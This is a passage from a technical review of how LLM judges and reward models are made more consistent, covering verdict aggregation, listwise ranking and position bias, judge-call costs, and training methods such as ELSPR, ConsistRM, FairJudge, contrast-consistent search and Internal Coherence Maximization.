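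The estimated weights tracked the judges' consistency more closely than their accuracy. The correlation of $1/d_k$ with the share of triples without a cycle was 0.90, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.72. A judge that always prefers longer answers could therefore earn a high weight, and Qian and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most of the jury would remain after aggregation.

In their results, keeping only the winner of each comparison worked better than using probabilities for some of the less consistent judges. For one DeepSeek model, the correlation was 0.361 with winners and 0.332 with probabilities. The method also needs token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often withhold.

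### Showing all the answers at once

A judge can instead read all the answers in one prompt and rank them. A single ranked list cannot contain a cycle, but the order of two answers may depend on which other answers are in the prompt.

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses such a judge to train a model that reasons about images. An automatic check first removes wrong answers, and the judge sorts the rest into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. An answer earns one point for each answer in a lower tier and half a point for each tie. The method divides each answer's points by the number of other answers, then subtracts the group's average score. If A is first, B and C tie, and D is last, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

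In a stability test, the judge evaluated the same answers to 500 problems four times. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored answers separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. This comparison may favour ranking, because wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero and would lower the average variance if they were included. It also doesn't cover pairwise judging. The trained models provide stronger evidence. They gave a correct answer with reasoning that supported it on 47.4% of problems when training rewarded only correct answers, 52.3% with separate scores added, and 54.7% with joint ranking.

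Long lists may not fit in one prompt. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, train a reward model that ranks several answers together, and split larger groups into subgroups. With eight answers in two subgroups of four, the model compares only 12 of the 28 pairs, and the best answer in a weak subgroup gets the same initial rank as the best in a strong one. They then re-sort the whole group, putting correct answers first and shorter correct answers ahead of longer ones. The model's ranks decide only the order among correct answers of similar length and among incorrect answers.

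### The effect of list position

A joint ranking can change when the same answers appear in a different order. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) measured this with films and books instead of judged answers. Three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters ranked lists of 25 items, each in 20 shuffled orders. The rankings were read from token probabilities, so random sampling did not affect them. Kendall's $\tau$ between rankings of the same items averaged 0.58 to 0.70, so two rankings disagreed on 15% to 21% of pairs on average.

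Combining three shuffled lists raised $\tau$ to between 0.72 and 0.80. Repeatedly selecting and removing the top item, then reshuffling the rest, raised it to between 0.76 and 0.83 but took 25 passes. STELLA, which corrects for the average effect of each position, put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method, but its $\tau$ was at most 0.12.

STELLA's result shows why an even average across positions doesn't guarantee consistent rankings. A method that ranked items at random would give every position the same chance of coming first, but its rankings would agree only by chance. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), language models ranked five answers at a time. Over 15,000 rankings, an answer's chance of coming first varied with its position only from 17.9% to 22.4%. This average bias is small, but it doesn't show how often shuffling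 the answers would change a particular ranking.

### The number of judge calls

The cost of comparing every pair grows with the square of the number of answers. For eight answers:

| Method | Judge calls | Times the judge reads each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 1 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 7 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 14 |
| One list | 1 | 1 |
| Three shuffled lists | 3 | 3 |

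If there are eight answers of 500 tokens each, the judge reads 56,000 tokens of answers to compare every pair in both orders, but 4,000 if it reads all the answers in a single list. Deleting verdicts to break cycles adds less than a millisecond.

Judging each pair of answers in only one order would halve the number of calls, but it is risky because the verdict can depend on the order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner in each of 1,200 pairs, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Using a jury multiplies the number of calls further. Eight judges comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders need 448 calls for each prompt.

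## Training evaluators to be consistent

Combining verdicts does not change the judge, so every new ranking needs the same extra calls. Developers can instead train the judge to give fewer contradictory verdicts. Much of the training signal can come from the judge's own answers to related questions, which helps when human labels are expensive or unreliable. The risk is that the judge becomes consistent by making the same mistake every time.

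### Removing cycles from the training data

Many judges are small models trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger one, and they learn its contradictions too. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes contradictory verdicts before training. For each question, the larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of answers from 14 language models, judging each pair in both orders. A pair was connected by one arrow if the same answer won both times, and by arrows in both directions otherwise.

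The method finds groups of answers in which a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other. Within each group, it ranks the answers by their total wins and discards the verdicts that don't fit this ranking. About 80% of the verdicts remain, and the method trains on them with an ordinary per-example loss, so examples are coupled only through the choice of data. Topological Consensus Rewards deletes verdicts in a similar way but computes rewards from the rest.

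The filter also removes order effects. A pair whose winner depends on presentation order has arrows in both directions, so it always falls inside a group and loses at least one of its two verdicts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reduced position bias in the data.

Yu and colleagues measure non-transitivity by the share of answers that belong to a group containing a contradiction. This measure gives high numbers. If seven answers form a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, all seven count, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. These are the averages over five test sets for judges based on Qwen2.5-7B:

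| Training data | Answers in a non-transitive group |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| All the teacher's verdicts | 59.9% |
| A random 80% of the verdicts | 60.1% |
| The filtered 80% | 46.7% |

The random sample shows that the improvement comes from which verdicts the filter removes, not from training on fewer verdicts. When each judge was also tested on the question sets it had not trained on, filtering reduced the share from 64.3% to 50.5%.

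Agreement with human verdicts rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The teacher agreed with people on 68.9% of comparisons, although 68.0% of the answers it judged were in non-transitive groups. The filtered judge was therefore more consistent than its teacher but agreed with people slightly less often.

ELSPR removes only errors that produce contradictions, so the verdicts it keeps can be consistent but wrong. For example, it would keep every verdict of a judge that always picked the longer answer. To avoid such errors, it relies on the teacher, which Yu and colleagues chose for its agreement with human labels.

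### Rewarding ordered triples and stable scores

The other training methods use reinforcement learning, usually GRPO. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, gives each a reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

*PreResQ-R1* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) trains a model to rate image quality from 1 to 5. One of its rewards covers three images at a time and is 1.0 if the model's scores put all three pairs in the same order as human ratings do, and 0.3 otherwise. Each comparison uses one score per image, so the comparisons cannot form cycles, although the paper presents this reward as a way to suppress cycles that rewards for single pairs would miss. The reward instead sets a stricter standard of accuracy, since getting two pairs right earns no more than getting none right.

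A different reward in the same system does measure the model's agreement with itself. The model scores the same image several times, and a score $s$ earns

$$e^{-|s-m|},$$

where $m$ is the median of three such scores. Scores of 3, 3.5 and 5 would earn 0.61, 1 and 0.22. The full version averages this over five aspects of quality.

The rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over five test sets, was 0.803 when training used only the reward for pairs. It rose to 0.845 with the self-agreement reward and to 0.862 with the reward for triples as well. Self-agreement produced the larger gain, but only in combination with rewards based on human ratings. If it were the only reward, a model could earn the maximum by giving every image a 3. Image encoders trained only to match two views collapse in the same way.

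### Rewarding agreement between repeated judgments

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, replace human labels in the reward with labels that the judge produces itself. The judge compares two answers, writes a critique, and outputs $y=-1$ if it prefers the first and $y=1$ if it prefers the second. It does this $K=8$ times for each training example, and training goes through the data four times. On each pass, the method calculates a provisional label

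$$\hat y=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}y_j+\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}e\right),$$

where $E$ contains the labels stored for this example on earlier passes. This follows the paper's pseudocode, since the printed equation divides the second sum by one too few. Judgment $j$ then receives the reward

$$r_j=\begin{cases}-5&\text{if its format is invalid}\\0&\text{if }\hat y=0\\1+b_j&\text{if }y_j=\hat y\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

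The bonus $b_j$ is 0.1 if the critique is among those closest in meaning to the other critiques, and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose five of the eight judgments favour the first answer and three favour the second, so their average is $-0.25$. If all the stored labels favour the second answer, their average is 1. The two averages sum to 0.75, which makes the provisional label 1. The three minority judgments receive rewards of 1 or 1.1, and the five majority judgments receive $-1$. A simple majority vote would have reversed these rewards.

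The stored labels make the target more stable, but they can also preserve an early mistake. As long as they all agree, only a unanimous vote against them can cancel the label, and even then the reward is zero instead of reversed. On balance they helped. The table gives the average accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| GRPO with human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
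| GRPO with majority votes | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

When Liang and colleagues removed the stored labels from ConsistRM, the larger model's accuracy fell to 70.4%, slightly below that of the untrained model. Rewarding agreement with the current majority therefore does not reliably help.

To test consistency, they counted how often the smaller judge was right in both orders of the answers. On RewardBench, this share rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 80.3%. The gap shrank from 8.9 to 6.1 points, so the judge became less sensitive to order. The reward does not guarantee this, because the answers appear in the same order in all eight judgments of an example, so a judge that always chose the first answer would never be penalized.

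Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the training data, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They removed every example on which all eight of the model's judgments matched the human label, which left the harder ones. The provisional labels agreed with the human labels 80% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps. Removing the examples with wrong provisional labels changed the average accuracy only from 73.5% to 73.3%, so those errors did little measurable harm.

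### Matching scores to choices

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) address contradictions between the scores a judge model gives individual answers and the choices it makes when comparing them. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 gave two answers scores of 6 and 8 separately but declared a tie when it compared them. They train their own judge with supervised learning on explained verdicts, then use DPO to reduce biases, and finally GRPO to make its scores agree with its comparisons.

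The reward in this last stage compares the judge's scores and choices separately with reference scores from the training data, not with each other. A choice gets a reward of 2 if it matches the order of the two reference scores. A score gets 2 minus its distance from the reference, or zero if the distance is greater than 2.

This reward measures accuracy on each example. It promotes consistency indirectly, because scores and choices that both match the references must also match each other. An inconsistent judge can still receive more points than a consistent one. Suppose the reference scores for two answers are 8 and 6. A judge that gives both answers a 7 but chooses the first contradicts itself, yet receives 4 of the 6 available points. A judge that gives them 6 and 8 and chooses the second is consistent but receives no points.

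On Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, the judge's scores and choices agreed in 60.6% of cases before training and 65.5% after. On another test set, agreement with human verdicts rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. It was 74.5% without the final stage of training, so that stage contributed about two points. They do not report how consistent the judge was without the final stage, so its share of the consistency gain is unknown. The method relies heavily on outside information, namely reference scores and verdicts from a stronger judge.

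### Making one verdict follow from many

Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B so that its verdict on a whole list of rules would follow from its verdicts on the individual rules. They first had the original model judge each rule separately, twice per conversation. These verdicts stay fixed during training and define a target $a_0$, the most severe verdict on any single rule. Since repeated verdicts can differ, $a_0$ has a probability distribution, which they calculate by treating the separate calls as independent. A verdict $\hat Y_C$ on the whole list earns

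$$r=\Pr\big[\hat Y_C=a_0\big].$$

Suppose the two samples for one rule are "violation" and "no violation", and both samples for every other rule are "no violation". Either verdict on the whole list then earns 0.5. If five rules have split samples, the target is "violation" with probability $1-0.5^5=0.97$. Occasional false alarms about single rules can therefore make the target for the whole list almost certain to be "violation".

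Training reduced inconsistency on new conversations from 70.9% to 37.5%. As intended, the judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. It could have earned the reward by changing the single-rule verdicts it writes before an overall verdict, but a penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged this. The trained judge also reasoned longer, using an average of 2,200 tokens instead of 1,600.

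These figures do not show whether the judge became more accurate, because the Model Spec has no answer key. Liao and colleagues note that training the single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the whole list would have been equally valid. Consistency alone does not determine which of two conflicting verdicts should change, so the developer has to decide.

### Why contradictions cannot define the truth

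An earlier method used consistency to look for truth inside a language model. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, in 2022. It turns each question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". A probe reads the model's activations and gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true. Without using any labels, training minimises the average of

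$$\big(p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part prevents the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5.

In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize this loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks. For example, a probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero for every question. For a thousand questions, all $2^{1000}$ ways of answering yes or no have zero loss.

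A linear probe can't represent all of these, since it finds only properties that the activations encode in a simple form. That restriction makes the method workable but doesn't single out truth. Swapping all of a probe's answers doesn't change its loss, so someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

A consistency requirement excludes only the labellings that violate it, and many wrong labellings satisfy it, including those of the earlier judge that picks answers by length.

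### Searching for a whole set of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that arbitrary labels usually fail. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a pretrained language model finds predictable from one another. For a dataset $D$ with inputs $x_i$ and proposed labels $y_i$, the score is

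$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

Each term of the sum measures how likely one example's label is under the model, given all the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count. The score couples the labels strongly, because changing one label can affect the terms for all the others.

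For 2,560 examples there are $2^{2560}$ possible sets of true-or-false labels, so ICM can only search for a good one:

1. It gives eight examples random labels.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It repairs any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by $\Delta$, it keeps the set with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ declines during the search.

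The search accepts a set of labels that is 5 points worse 61% of the time at $T=10$ but only 0.7% of the time at $T=1$. It can therefore escape from a poor set early on, while $T$ is high. In one test, accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong.

Giving every example the same label makes the labels predictable, and the contradiction rules guard against this degenerate solution. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. For questions, two different answers can't both be correct, although this rule alone still allows the judge to call every answer wrong. Without the rules, the search almost always ended in the degenerate solution on comparisons of chatbot answers, but rarely on factual questions.

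The score's penalty for contradictions would be too weak by itself. With $\alpha=50$, a contradiction lowers the score less than a drop in the probability of one label from 90% to 86% does, which is why the method also repairs contradictions directly.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with CCS and with models trained on labels from the datasets:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Dataset labels |
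|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this factual claim true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two directions for each task, which favors CCS. On the last task, the dataset labels come from one annotator per example, while the test labels are majority votes of four people, so the human labels that ICM beat there were noisy. ICM also reached 80% accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, compared with 60% for people.

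ICM uses no task labels, but it depends on the task description and contradiction rules that people write, and on the concepts in the pretrained model. To test this dependence, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. In the task description, they asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun.

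The opposite case is more worrying for evaluators. If a model strongly associated quality with length, labels that always favoured the longer answer would be predictable from one another and free of contradictions, so ICM would score them highly. Wen and colleagues therefore say that people still need to check whether the model has interpreted the task as intended.

They also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A policy trained with that reward model did about as well on average as one trained with human labels. The ICM policy did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, according to the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On the two hardest test sets, where most of the reward models were close to chance, the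 one trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy.

### Agreement with other models

Comparing a model's answers with each other cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, but another model may not make that error. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compares self-consistency with a jury of models as ways to choose among 12 solutions written by Qwen3-235B. Self-consistency picks the most common answer among the 12. The jury consists of Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers. Each solves the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the most common of their four answers determines the choice.

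| Method of choosing | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scores its own solutions | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Self-consistency | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Jury | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was on AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the jury's lead over self-consistency was not statistically significant. A jury can also do better because its other members are better at the task, so Liu also compared panels of the same size and accuracy, and attributes the advantage to errors that are less correlated across models. The outside information in this method comes from the training of the other models.

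These results concern the choice of answers to problems, where wrong answers tend to scatter and the correct one accumulates votes. Liu gives a formula for the share of problems on which all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer:

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac1\rho-1.$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. For four models with $a=0.7$, $\rho=0.5$ and $s=0.5$, the predicted share is 0.8%. The measured share was between 0% and 4% on the mathematics benchmarks, but 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, where wrong answers are spread over fewer options.

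Judges are more likely to agree on a wrong verdict when they compare two answers and can't declare a tie, because there is only one wrong verdict, so $s=1$. With the same accuracy and correlation, all four judges would agree on the wrong verdict in 12% of comparisons.
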